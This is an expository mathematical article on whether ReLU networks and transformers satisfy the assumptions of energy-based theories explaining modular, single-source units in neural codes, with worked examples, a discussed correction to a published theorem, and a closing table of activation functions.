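# Whether ReLU networks and transformers meet the assumptions of source-independence modularity theory

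## What does the theory claim, and what does it assume?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many simple computing units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activity, and the activities of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the network's final outputs are close to the correct ones.

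This recipe does not determine what any one unit's activity will represent. Suppose a network is given pictures of an object that varies in size and in its position along a shelf. Size and position are the underlying variables that generate the pictures, and such variables are called sources. One unit might respond to position alone. This is a single-source unit, meaning that its activity depends on at most one source. Another unit might respond to a blend of the two, with high activity for large objects on the left and low activity for small ones on the right. This is a mixed unit, meaning that its activity depends on two or more sources. A layer's code, the whole pattern of its activities, is modular if it contains no mixed units.

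Grid cells in the rodent brain fire at a regular lattice of places, and object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object, while many neurons in the prefrontal cortex seem to respond to mixtures of variables. Studies of artificial networks have also found both specialized and mixed units. The amount of information carried cannot explain the difference, because a mixed code can carry just as much. For example, one network might use one unit for size and another for position, while a second network uses one unit for their sum and another for their difference. A later layer could recover size and position from either pair.

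Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proposed that modularity arises because it saves energy. They proved that statistically independent sources end up in separate units if activities cannot fall below zero, like the firing rates of real neurons, and the code uses as little energy as possible. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with a weaker and more exact condition on the ranges of the sources. Both proofs are about a simplified model, not the networks that engineers train. How far they apply to those networks depends on what the model leaves out.

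### Why independent sources separate

Write $s$ for the list of sources and $z$ for the list of activities in a layer. The theory deals with affine codes, in which every activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant:

$$z = Ms + b$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each unit and one column for each source, so a single-source unit's row has at most one nonzero entry. The activity energy of the code, $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$, is the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over the data.

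Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Each source has mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. Among all affine codes whose activities are never negative and whose variances sum to a positive constant $C$, those with the least activity energy contain only single-source units. The variance requirement rules out a silent layer, which would use no energy but carry no information.

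The proof uses the fact that the mean square of any quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. Since the sources average zero, a unit's mean activity is its bias, so the total energy is the sum of the variances plus the sum of the squared biases. The variances add up to $C$ for every code, so only reducing the sum of the squared biases can lower the energy.

How small can a bias be? It has to lift the lowest value that the weighted sum ever takes up to zero. Independence does its main work at this point. No source's value constrains another's, so somewhere in the data all the sources push the unit down at once, and the lowest value of the sum is the sum of the separate lowest values. Unit $j$ then needs a bias of at least $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$, and anything above that is waste. Squaring this bias produces the squared weights, whose total the variance requirement already determines,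 and also products of different weights in the same row. The energy comes to

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for every code being compared. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when each row of $M$ has at most one nonzero entry, that is, when the code is modular.

For example, two independent sources that are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 each have variance 1/3. A mixed unit with the weighted sum $0.8s_1 - 0.6s_2$ reaches −1.4 when $s_1=-1$ and $s_2=1$, so it needs a bias of 1.4 to stay nonnegative. Its variance is (0.64 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.33, and its energy is the variance plus the squared bias, 0.33 + 1.96, or about 2.29. Two single-source units that carry the same sources at the same strengths need biases of 0.8 and 0.6. Their variances also add up to about 0.33,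 but their squared biases add up to only 1, so their total energy is about 1.33. The total is lower because 0.8 and 0.6 are squared separately instead of being added first.

That comparison is between one mixed unit and two single-source units, and one mixed unit could not convey both sources. A fairer comparison adds a second mixed unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8, so that the mixed pair is a rotation of the pair $s_1+1$, $s_2+1$. The mixed pair then has an energy of 4.59, and the single-source pair has an energy of 2.67. Without the nonnegativity requirement, both biases could be zero and both pairs would have an energy of 0.67, so neither would be more efficient.

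Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the code represents every source, which matters for real networks. A layer can attain the minimum with all of its total variance $C$ devoted to one source. Theorem 2 rules this out by requiring the layer's activities to reproduce observed data $x = Ds$, a linear mixture of the sources, without error through a linear readout $x = Wz + b_x$. The sum of the squared readout weights is fixed. If the columns of $D$ are orthogonal and of equal length, the least-energy codes are again modular, and every source has at least one unit. A corrected version of the paper explicitly requires the code to be affine here too, a condition the published theorem omitted. The result does not require the layer to receive the sources separately.

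### From independence to range

The bias argument uses less than full independence. What drives up the cost of a mixed unit is that its sources reach their worst values together on some data point, and this can happen among sources that are strongly correlated. Dorrell and colleagues built their theory on that observation. They consider a layer that encodes the sources and decodes them again without error, and they look for the weights and biases that minimise

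$$\langle\|z\|^2\rangle + \lambda\left(\|W_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\right)$$

subject to $z = W_{\text{in}}s+b_{\text{in}}$, $s = W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}$ and $z\geq 0$. Angle brackets stand for an average over the data set. The second term is the weight energy, the sum of the squared weights into and out of the layer, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its price relative to activity. The biases are free.

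Their main theorem gives a test that applies to any data set. It starts by centring the sources, which means subtracting from each its own average; $\bar s$ denotes the result. It then fixes the signs. A single-source unit can carry a source or its negative, and the cheaper choice is the one that dips less far below the mean, so the theorem flips every source whose lowest centred value lies further from zero than its highest. After that, the optimal code is modular if and only if

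$$\left(\min_i\, w\cdot\bar s^{(i)}\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}w_jw_k\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j\left(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

for every list of weights $w$, where $i$ runs over the data points. Each $w$ describes a candidate mixed unit. On the left are the square of the bias it would need and the extra variance it would have because its sources are correlated. On the right are the squared biases of the single-source units that could replace it. If even one candidate comes out cheaper than its replacements, the optimum contains mixed units. (When $w$ has a single positive entry the two sides are equal, so the strict inequality makes sense only for weights that really mix.)

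As an example of the test, suppose the data are the four corners of a square, $(\pm1,\pm1)$, in equal proportions. Both sources have mean zero and range from −1 to 1, and they are uncorrelated. The lowest value of $w\cdot\bar s$ is $-(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, so the test requires $(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2 > w_1^2+w_2^2$. The left side is larger by $2|w_1w_2|$, which is positive for every mixed unit, so the optimum is modular.

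If the corner $(-1,-1)$ is now deleted and the other three have equal weight, each source has mean 1/3, and centring turns its two values into 2/3 and −4/3. Each source falls further below its mean than it rises above it, so both need flipping, which gives the points $(-2/3,-2/3)$, $(-2/3,4/3)$ and $(4/3,-2/3)$. The average product $\langle\bar s_1\bar s_2\rangle$ is −4/9. For the candidate $w=(-1,-1)$, which adds the two original sources, the lowest value of $w\cdot\bar s$ is −2/3. The left side of the inequality is then 4/9 − 8/9 = −4/9 and the right side is 8/9, so the inequality fails and the optimum is mixed. Comparing the energies directly confirms this. On the three remaining points $s_1+s_2$ equals 2, 0 and 0, so a unit that carries the sum needs no bias and has energy 4/3, while the two single-source units $1-s_1$ and $1-s_2$ have a combined energy of 8/3.

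A separate theorem gives an equivalent geometric condition. It uses a matrix $F$ with the squared minima $(\min_i \bar s_j^{(i)})^2$ on its diagonal and the negated covariances $-\langle\bar s_j\bar s_k\rangle$ elsewhere. The points $y$ for which $y^{T}F^{-1}y=1$ usually form an ellipse, and the optimal code is modular exactly when this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the centred data, the shape of a rubber band stretched round all the points. For the four corners, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square and touches the middle of each side. With three corners, $F$ has no inverse and the ellipse flattens into a line segment from $(-2/3,-2/3)$ to $(2/3,2/3)$, which extends past the long side of the triangle, towards the missing corner. If $F$ has a negative eigenvalue, the set of points is unbounded, so no hull can contain it and the optimal code must be mixed.

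Geometrically, the condition is that the data are rectangular enough. This leads to the corollary that gives the 2024 paper its title. If the sources are range-independent, meaning that every combination of their extreme values occurs in the data, however rarely, the optimum is modular even when the sources are correlated. For example, if 45 percent of the data lie on each of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and 5 percent on each of the other two corners, the sources have a correlation of 0.8. The inequality still holds for every mixed unit, although the margin shrinks from $2|w_1w_2|$ to $0.4|w_1w_2|$ in the worst direction.

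The formal statement of that corollary checks the sources two at a time, while the gloss beneath it refers to all the corners, and with three sources these conditions differ. Take the four points $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$ in equal proportions. Any two sources take all four combinations of their extreme values, so the pairwise condition holds. But the three sources are never all −1 at once, so the all-corners condition fails. For $w=(1,1,1)$ the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is 3, so the main theorem predicts a mixed code. Only the all-corners version of the corollary follows from the proof.

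Range independence is sufficient but not necessary for a modular optimum, since a hull with slightly clipped corners can still contain the ellipse. This result also generalizes further than the rest of the theory. Dorrell and colleagues extend it to sources with several dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, and to activity penalties that use a power other than the square, as long as the power is greater than 1. If the penalty is the plain sum of the activities, a mixed code can tie with a modular one, so minimizing energy no longer decides between them.

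The full condition is very strict for finite samples. The ellipse always touches the edge of the data's bounding box at the lowest value of each source, so the hull must reach that exact point, and a random sample from a continuous distribution almost never does. The exact optimum for such a sample is then slightly mixed even if the underlying sources are independent. However, in the paper's numerical solutions, the amount by which the inequalities fail is a good guide to how mixed the optimum is, and with plenty of data the failure is tiny. For trained networks, it therefore makes more sense to measure the degree of mixing than to apply the theorem as a yes-or-no test.

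A more practical worry is that the theory's prediction can depend on one rare point. If the corner $(-1,-1)$ of the square makes up 1 percent of the data and each of the other corners makes up 33 percent, then for the candidate unit that adds the two sources, the left side of the inequality is about 6.1 and the right side about 0.9. Without that corner, they were −0.44 and 0.89. The rare corner can reverse the prediction because the model requires perfect decoding of every point. When Dorrell and colleagues replaced that requirement with a penalty on errors and ran this case numerically, a high penalty gave a modular code and a low one gave a mixed code, because decoding the rare corner badly then added less to the loss than the bias needed to decode it well.

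### What weight energy contributes

The objective penalises weights as well as activity, but the two penalties do not both push towards single-source units, at least not in the same way. The column of $W_{\text{in}}$ that belongs to a source is its encoding vector, which describes how strongly, and through which units, the layer carries that source. Dorrell and colleagues prove a lemma about codes whose encoding vectors have fixed lengths. These codes all have the same input-weight energy, which is the sum of the squared lengths, but their readout energy depends on the angles between the encoding vectors. A readout vector can recover its source without interference only if it is orthogonal to the encoding vectors of all the other sources. When the encoding vectors are orthogonal to one another, each readout vector can point along its own source's encoding vector, but when they overlap, it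 needs an additional component to cancel the interference, which increases the energy.

Weight energy is therefore lowest when the encoding vectors are orthogonal. A modular code has this property, because sources that share no units cannot overlap. So does every rotation of a modular code. The two uniform sources from before illustrate the point, with all encoding vectors of length 1 and energies rounded to two decimals:

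| Units in the code | Activity energy | Squared input weights | Squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1+1$ and $s_2+1$ | 2.67 | 2 | 2 |
| $0.8s_1-0.6s_2+1.4$ and $0.6s_1+0.8s_2+1.4$ | 4.59 | 2 | 2 |
| $s_1+0.6s_2+1.6$ and $0.8s_2+0.8$ | 3.87 | 2 | 3.13 |

Weight energy is the same for the first two codes and different for the last. Only activity energy distinguishes the first two, and only because activities have to stay above zero. An objective that penalized only weights could be minimized by what interpretability researchers call subspace modularity, where separate sources occupy separate directions of the activity space but individual units remain mixed. The weight penalty is still needed to stop the code from shrinking towards zero, since a code with very small activities would need very large readout weights.

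This division of roles also explains why $\lambda$ is absent from the inequality. Suppose that the test holds for every $w$. Then, at any given set of encoding lengths, replacing mixed units with single-source ones lowers the activity energy and cannot raise the weight energy, so the modular code is optimal for any $\lambda$. Now suppose that the test fails for some $w$. Start from the best modular code and add a spare unit with the tiny weights $\varepsilon w$, trimming the existing units so that each source keeps its encoding length. The activity energy falls in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The weight energy rises only by order $\varepsilon^4$, because the modular code minimises it at those encoding lengths. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the mixed code therefore has lower total energy, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The coefficient affects how strongly the optimal code represents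 each source, but not whether the units are mixed.

All of this assumes that the sources reach the layer along orthogonal directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) covers the case where they don't. Its layer receives and reconstructs $x = As$, where each column of $A$ is the direction in which one source enters the input. When two columns overlap, small changes to the modular code affect the weight energy to first order, lowering it for encodings that overlap in the same way as the columns. This effect trades off against the saving in activity, which is also first-order. The ellipse test still applies, but its matrix $F$ now contains both $A^{T}A$ and $\lambda$. If the columns are orthogonal, $\lambda$ cancels and $F$ reduces to the 2024 matrix.

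Suppose the sources take the four corners of the square, which makes them perfectly independent, and their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. The 2026 formula then gives a modular optimum when $\lambda$ is below about 0.61 and a mixed one when it is above. Once the dot product exceeds 0.5, the optimum is mixed at every $\lambda$. This counts against a suggestion that Whittington and colleagues made without a proof, that a sufficiently small weight cost would favour single-source units for any arrangement of the inputs. Overlap can also make the optimum modular for sources that would mix if their directions were at right angles.

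The assumption of orthogonal inputs can be plausible. As Whittington and colleagues point out, a few random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so data with many measurements and few sources can come close to meeting it. It is harder to be confident that the assumption holds for a hidden layer deep inside a trained network, because the layer's input directions depend on training.

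### The bridge to real networks

Dorrell and colleagues say that two parts of their objective have "common analogues" in modern machine learning. Nonnegativity corresponds to the ReLU, and economy of weights corresponds to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. If these analogies are close, many ordinary networks already meet the theory's conditions, and single-source units should be common in them. Otherwise, the theorems describe a model that engineers rarely train.

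The remark includes no counterpart for activity energy. This omission is awkward because activity energy is the term that distinguishes a modular code from its rotations. Most training objectives contain no such term. Whittington and colleagues added one to their supervised networks and plain autoencoders, along with a ReLU or an explicit penalty on negative activity.

The proofs rely on the following assumptions, each of which a trained network may or may not satisfy:

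1. The code is affine. Over the whole of the data, each activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, with no bend anywhere.
2. A free bias secures nonnegativity. Each unit has a bias that can take any value, and the objective charges for it only through the activity that it adds.
3. The objective contains an explicit charge for activity energy.
4. The objective also charges for weight energy, on the weights into the layer and on those out of it. (Theorem 2 of 2022 instead gives the squared readout weights a set total.)
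5. A linear readout recovers the sources, or a linear mixture of them, exactly. The 2026 paper has a version of the theorem for imperfect reconstruction, in which the answer depends on how heavily the objective charges for activity and weights relative to error.
6. The layer has at least as many units as there are sources. The theorems of 2024 and 2026 ask for at least one more, since the argument that mixing can win needs a spare unit.
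7. Training reaches the optimum. Dorrell and colleagues showed in 2026 that, given enough units, the problem becomes convex when rewritten in terms of the dot products between activity patterns, so that in those terms every local optimum is a global one. This is a fact about the objective, and none of the theorems follows the path that gradient descent takes through the weights.

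## Does a ReLU impose nonnegativity in the way the theory assumes?

In the theorems, a unit's activity stays nonnegative because its bias is large enough to lift its weighted sum to zero or above on every data point. A ReLU unit can have such a bias too, but it doesn't need one, because the ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

As an example, let the source $s$ be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The unit $s+1$ encodes every value of the source and has an activity energy of 4/3. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ has an energy of only 1/6, but it outputs zero for every negative value, so those values can't be distinguished from its output. A second unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, can encode the negative values. The two units form a rectified pair, which neuroscientists call an ON-OFF pair. Subtracting the second from the first gives $s$ exactly, and their combined energy is 1/3, a quarter of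 the energy of the raised-bias unit $s+1$.

The theorems cover a ReLU unit only if its weighted sum plus bias never goes negative on the data. In that case the ReLU clips nothing, and the unit is affine in the sources as long as its inputs are. With clipping, a unit's mean activity no longer equals its bias, and the bias no longer has to offset the lowest value of the weighted sum. The argument that mixed units need heavily penalized biases relies on both relationships.

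### The correction to Theorem 2

As published, Theorem 2 of Whittington and colleagues seemed to avoid this restriction. It required a linear readout from the layer but did not require the layer itself to be affine in the sources. They relied on that generality to explain why the last hidden layer of their trained ReLU networks contained single-source units, arguing that the theory should apply directly because the layer projects linearly to the targets. Jacob Zavatone-Veth then found an error in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues responded with a corrected version, which shows that the theorem is false without the assumption that the code is affine.

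The gap was in a step that looks harmless. The proof started from the readout equation $x = Wz + b_x$ and solved it for the activities $z$. When there are more units than sources, the equation has many solutions:

$$z = W^{+}(x-b_x) + (I-W^{+}W)\,h(s)$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which gives the shortest solution, and $h$ can be any function of the sources. The published proof kept the first term and dropped the second. The readout maps the dropped term to zero, so the term doesn't change the decoded data. But it can be a nonlinear function of the sources, and it affects whether the activities are nonnegative.

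A rectified pair shows what the dropped term can do:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\tfrac{s}{2}+\tfrac{|s|}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)=-\tfrac{s}{2}+\tfrac{|s|}{2}$$

The readout subtracts the second unit from the first, so $|s|/2$ cancels. An affine code with the same readout has to use a constant in place of $|s|/2$. For a source between −1 and 1, that constant must be at least 1/2 to keep both units nonnegative at the most extreme data point, and the same constant is added at every other data point. The term $|s|/2$ varies with the source, so it adds only the minimum required to keep both units nonnegative at each data point.

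The corrected theorem changes the assumptions in three ways. The code must be affine, $z = Ms + b$. The sum of the squared readout weights must be fixed, whereas the published theorem required only that it be finite. If the sum is only required to be finite, no minimum exists, because shrinking the activities and enlarging the readout weights to match always reduces the energy. Activities may also equal zero, whereas the published theorem required them to be strictly positive. Whittington and colleagues also repaired a formula for $W$ that the old proof had stated without justification, and they constructed a code that attains the minimum.

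The correction does not affect Theorem 1 and the range theorems of 2024, because they already assumed affine codes. Whittington and colleagues now say that their evidence is empirical for nonlinear codes.

### The counterexample

Their counterexample uses two independent sources, each uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and a layer of four units. The observed data are four linear mixtures of the sources, with orthogonal columns of length 1, so every other condition of the theorem holds. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives

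$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

and the four units are the rectified pairs of these two quantities: $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. Each of them depends on both sources. A linear readout recovers $u$ and $v$ by subtraction and rebuilds the data from them without error, with squared readout weights that total 4.

At most one unit of a pair is active at a time, so the squared activities of the first pair add up to $u^2$ and those of the second to $v^2$. The activity energy is the average of $u^2+v^2$, which is 2/3. The corrected Theorem 2 gives 4/3 as the minimum energy of any affine code with the same sum of squared readout weights. The single-source units $(1+s_1)/2$, $(1-s_1)/2$, $(1+s_2)/2$ and $(1-s_2)/2$ form an affine code that reaches this minimum. A fully mixed layer can therefore represent the same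 sources with half the energy of the best affine code.

No nonnegative code can have an average energy below 2/3 with that readout total. To prove this, Whittington and colleagues compare the activities at a data point $s$ with the activities at its mirror image $-s$. The readout must map the difference between the two activity patterns to a difference of $2s$ in the sources. Since its squared weights total only 4 across the two sources, the squared length of the activity difference must average at least 4/3. Because both patterns are nonnegative, the squared length of their difference is at most the sum of their squared lengths. The two mirror images are equally likely, so the average energy must be at least half of 4/3, which is 2/3.

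Equality holds only if no unit is active at both $s$ and $-s$. A unit with a raised bias is active at both points in almost every such pair, and this overlap accounts for its excess energy.

### A tie between single-source and mixed pairs

This example does not show that ReLU networks prefer mixed units. The calculations in this part and the next are not in the papers, but they use only the codes already described.

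The energy of the counterexample does not depend on the 45-degree angle, because any rotation of the sources preserves the sum of squares, so $u^2+v^2=s_1^2+s_2^2$. If the angle is zero, the units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s_2)$. These are all single-source, and their energy is also 2/3. Single-source and mixed rectified pairs therefore have the same squared activity energy.

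Squared weights give the same tie, because a rotation changes neither the total squared input weights nor the total squared readout weights. The table compares three codes for the two uniform sources and includes the average summed activity, which is used below.

| Units in the code | Activity energy | Average summed activity | Squared input weights | Squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
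| $(1\pm s_1)/2$ and $(1\pm s_2)/2$ | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1 | 4 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm s_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm s_2)$ | 0.67 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm v)$ | 0.67 | 0.94 | 4 | 4 |

The tie holds at each data point, not just on average, so it doesn't depend on how often each combination of source values occurs or whether some corners of the square are missing. Range independence determines whether the optimal affine code is modular, but it doesn't favor any rotation of these rectified pairs over another.

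If the sources fill the whole square and the readout is exact, a ReLU layer cannot usefully avoid both raised biases and rectified pairs. A clipped unit's response has a crease along the line where its total input crosses zero. The decoded sources have no creases, so the readout must cancel this one using another unit with a crease along the same line. If that unit is active on the same side of the line, the two contribute nothing beyond what a single unit could, and if it is active on the opposite side, they form a rectified pair.

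The table also shows that the rectified pairs have four times as much input-weight energy as the code with raised biases. The counterexample leaves this out because Theorem 2 limits readout weights but does not penalize input weights. The objective in the 2024 theory penalizes both, with coefficient $\lambda$. Since the readout weights are equal, the comparison is between $4/3+\lambda$ for the raised biases and $2/3+4\lambda$ for the rectified pairs. The rectified pairs have the lower objective if $\lambda$ is below 2/9. If it is above 2/9, the single-source code with raised biases has a lower objective than every rotation of the rectified pairs. Optimizing the overall scale of each layer doesn't change which code has the lower objective.

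This matters for interpreting experiments, because regularised ReLU networks often form single-source units. Because of the tie, squared activity energy and clipping cannot explain that result by themselves. A large enough penalty on input weights could explain it by making clipping unfavourable, and so could the path that training takes.

### An absolute-value cost breaks the tie

Some training objectives penalise the sum of the activities instead of the sum of their squares. For nonnegative units this is an absolute-value penalty, the usual way to encourage sparse activity. The summed activity of a rectified pair is $|u|$, and a rotation does change the average of $|u|$.

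For a uniform source, $|s|$ averages 1/2, so the total cost of the two unrotated pairs is 1.00. The sum $s_1+s_2$ has an average absolute value of 2/3, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives about 0.47 for each pair rotated by 45 degrees, or 0.94 in total. The cost falls steadily as the angle goes from zero to 45 degrees, so for uniform sources an absolute-value cost is lowest when the pairs are most thoroughly mixed, about 6 percent below its unrotated value.

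This reverses the pattern Dorrell and colleagues found for affine codes, where a squared cost favours single-source units when the sources are range-independent, while an absolute-value cost can guarantee only a tie. It also fits a report by Whittington and colleagues that sparsity constraints did not produce single-source units in shallow linear networks trained on six independent uniform sources. A linear unit can take either sign, and its absolute activity $|u|$ equals the summed activity of a rectified pair.

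With sparse sources, however, mixing increases total activity. Suppose each source is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The expected total activity is $p$ for the single-source pairs and $\sqrt2\,p\,(1-p/3)$ for the mixed pairs, which are rotated by 45 degrees, so mixing reduces activity only if $p$ is above about 0.88. At $p=0.1$, the total is 0.100 for the single-source pairs and 0.137 for the mixed pairs, because a source that is active alone drives two units instead of one when the pairs are mixed.

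The shape of the distribution explains both results. At a given variance, a flat distribution has a large average absolute value, and a distribution with a spike at zero has a small one. Adding independent sources of either kind moves the distribution towards a bell curve, whose average absolute value lies in between. For independent bell-curve sources of equal variance, the average absolute value is the same at every angle, since rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

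### What convexity adds for ReLU layers

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell et al., 2026) goes beyond affine codes. If the code can be any nonnegative function of the data and a linear readout decodes it, the problem is still convex in the dot products between activity patterns. The same is true for networks with one wide hidden layer of ReLU units.

The argument uses the ReLU to show that the set of achievable dot products is convex, meaning that any weighted average of achievable dot products is also achievable. Suppose we have two ReLU layers that receive the same input. We multiply all the weights and biases of one by $\sqrt\theta$ and those of the other by $\sqrt{1-\theta}$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and put the layers side by side. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the result is another ReLU layer whose dot products are the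 average of the original ones, with weights $\theta$ and $1-\theta$.

The proofs require at least as many units as data points, far more than practical networks have, though a solution that uses few units remains optimal in a narrower layer. Dorrell and colleagues prove convexity for squared activity and squared readout weights, but for squared input weights only when the encoder is affine. That part of the argument therefore doesn't cover a ReLU network with weight decay on both layers.

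Convexity also doesn't guarantee a unique best solution, as the tie between rectified pairs shows. At the data points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the activity patterns of the unrotated pairs have a dot product of 1, while those of the pairs rotated by 45 degrees have a dot product of 0. Both codes are optimal for the counterexample's problem, so their averages are too. A layer of eight units can contain both sets of pairs, each scaled by $1/\sqrt2$. Half its units are single-source and half are mixed, but its activity energy is still 2/3 and its squared readout weights still total 4.

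Dorrell and colleagues do prove a uniqueness theorem for individual units, but it concerns a different kind of rotation. If a nonnegative code has the best possible dot products, any other code with the same dot products must be a rotation or reflection of its activities. If those activities also meet a condition on how widely they spread, every rotation or reflection makes some activity negative unless it only reorders the units, so all nonnegative codes with those dot products contain the same units.

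The condition resembles the ellipse test for sources. The convex hull of the activity patterns must contain an ellipse centred on the mean activities, whose half-width along each unit's axis equals that unit's mean. The ellipse may touch the edge of the hull only where it meets the axes. A uniform rectified pair meets this condition. Its activities lie along the two axes between 0 and 1, so their hull is a triangle, and both means are 1/4. A circle of radius 1/4 around $(1/4,1/4)$ fits inside the triangle and touches its edge only at the two axes.

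Rotating the activities of such a pair therefore makes some of them negative. But the rotation in the counterexample acts on the sources before the ReLU and changes the dot products, so the uniqueness theorem does not rule it out.

### When does one variable get two units?

So far the rectified pairs have represented sources that spread evenly around zero. Dorrell and colleagues also asked when splitting a variable in two is worthwhile. They were motivated by the fact that cells in the retina come in ON and OFF types, whereas many sparse codes in the cortex do not split their variables this way.

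They considered a single variable $x$, any nonnegative code for it, and an exact linear readout with a constant. The objective adds the squared activity to $\lambda$ times the squared readout weights. Although the code can have any shape, the best units turn out to be shaped like ReLUs. Each is a scaled copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)$ or of $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-x)$, with one threshold $t$ for the whole layer. At the best scales, the cost of such a code is

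$$2\sqrt{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{\langle \mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)^2\rangle}+\sqrt{\langle \mathrm{ReLU}(t-x)^2\rangle}\right)$$

If the threshold is at the lowest value of $x$, the OFF unit never fires and the layer can do without it. What remains is an ON unit that the ReLU never clips. Measure $x$ from its lowest value, so that this value is zero, and raise the threshold by a small amount. The ON unit now fires less on most of the data, but an OFF unit has to fire whenever $x$ is zero. Comparing the saving with the new expense gives the condition for keeping a single ON unit:

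$$P(x=0)>\frac{\langle x\rangle^2}{\langle x^2\rangle}$$

This assumes that a single ON unit requires less energy than a single OFF unit; otherwise the same reasoning applies to the OFF unit. The threshold matched Dorrell and colleagues' numerical solutions.

A variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly zero, so the condition fails and the best code splits the variable across two units. Splitting it at a threshold of 1/2 lowers the total loss by about 29 percent. If the variable is instead exactly zero on a fraction of the data and uniform between 0 and 1 on the rest, a direct calculation from the condition shows that the best code uses a single ON unit when that fraction exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent.

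Sparsity here depends on how often a source takes its lowest value, not how often it is near zero. A source that is usually zero but sometimes positive and sometimes negative still gets a rectified pair of units. Both units output zero when the source is zero, whereas a single unit would need a raised bias on all of the data to represent a few negative values.

### Sparse features in a ReLU layer

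Some features of images or text, such as the presence of a dog or a French word, are plausibly absent from most inputs and positive when present. For any nonnegative feature, the ratio $\langle x\rangle^2/\langle x^2\rangle$ is at most the fraction of the data on which the feature is present. Such a feature therefore meets the condition for a single ON unit if it is absent from more than half the data.

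That unit can be a scaled copy of the feature, with no bias. Its total before the ReLU is zero when the feature is absent and positive otherwise, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the unit is affine on the data. A ReLU layer can therefore meet the theorems' assumptions when features are nonnegative and sparse, but tends not to when they are signed or dense.

They also break the tie between single-source and mixed units, this time under squared costs. Suppose two independent features are each present with probability 0.1 and uniform between 0 and 1 when present. A single-source code needs two units. A code rotated by 45 degrees represents the sum and difference of the features instead. The sum is never negative and needs only one unit, but the difference takes both signs and needs a rectified pair. At equal scales, the two codes have the same activity energy, but the mixed code uses three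 units, and its squared input weights and squared readout weights each total 3 instead of 2. If every unit has its best scale, the combined cost of activity and readout is about 20 percent higher for the mixed code. This calculation, which again is not from the papers, tests only one rotation, so it does not prove that the single-source code is the best possible.

Suppose two features never occur together, each has a fixed strength when present, and the layer is silent when both are absent. The layer then has one activity pattern for each feature. The lengths of these patterns determine the activity energy, and for any given lengths, the readout weights are smallest when the patterns are orthogonal. Two nonnegative patterns are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. A nonnegative code that minimizes activity energy and readout weights therefore has no unit that responds to both features,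 whether or not the code is affine. Whittington and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about categories, which they expect to occupy separate groups of units, and they noted that a sparsity constraint could have the same effect.

These comparisons assume that the layer has at least one unit for each feature. If there are more independent features than units, no linear readout can recover every feature exactly, and the layer can't use the single-source code.

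## What changes with GELU, gated units and missing biases?

The bias argument requires an activity that cannot fall below zero and a bias that can rise as far as necessary with no penalty except on the activity it adds. A ReLU layer can have both, but most current language models use other activation functions, and many of these models have no biases.

In the table below, $t$ is a unit's total input, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The last three rows are gated units, which compute two weighted sums of the input, a gate $g$ and a value $v$, then apply an activation function to $g$ and multiply the result by $v$.

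| Function | Formula | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,t)$ | zero or above |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,t)^2$ | zero or above |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^t)$ | always above zero |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | about −0.17 or above |
| SiLU (or Swish) | $t\,\sigma(t)$ | about −0.28 or above |
| Leaky ReLU | $t$ if positive, otherwise $\alpha t$ with a small $\alpha$ such as 0.01 | any value |
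| Tanh | $(e^t-e^{-t})/(e^t+e^{-t})$ | between −1 and 1 |
| ReGLU | $\max(0,g)\,v$ | any value |
| GeGLU | $\mathrm{GELU}(g)\,v$ | any value |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,v$ | any value |

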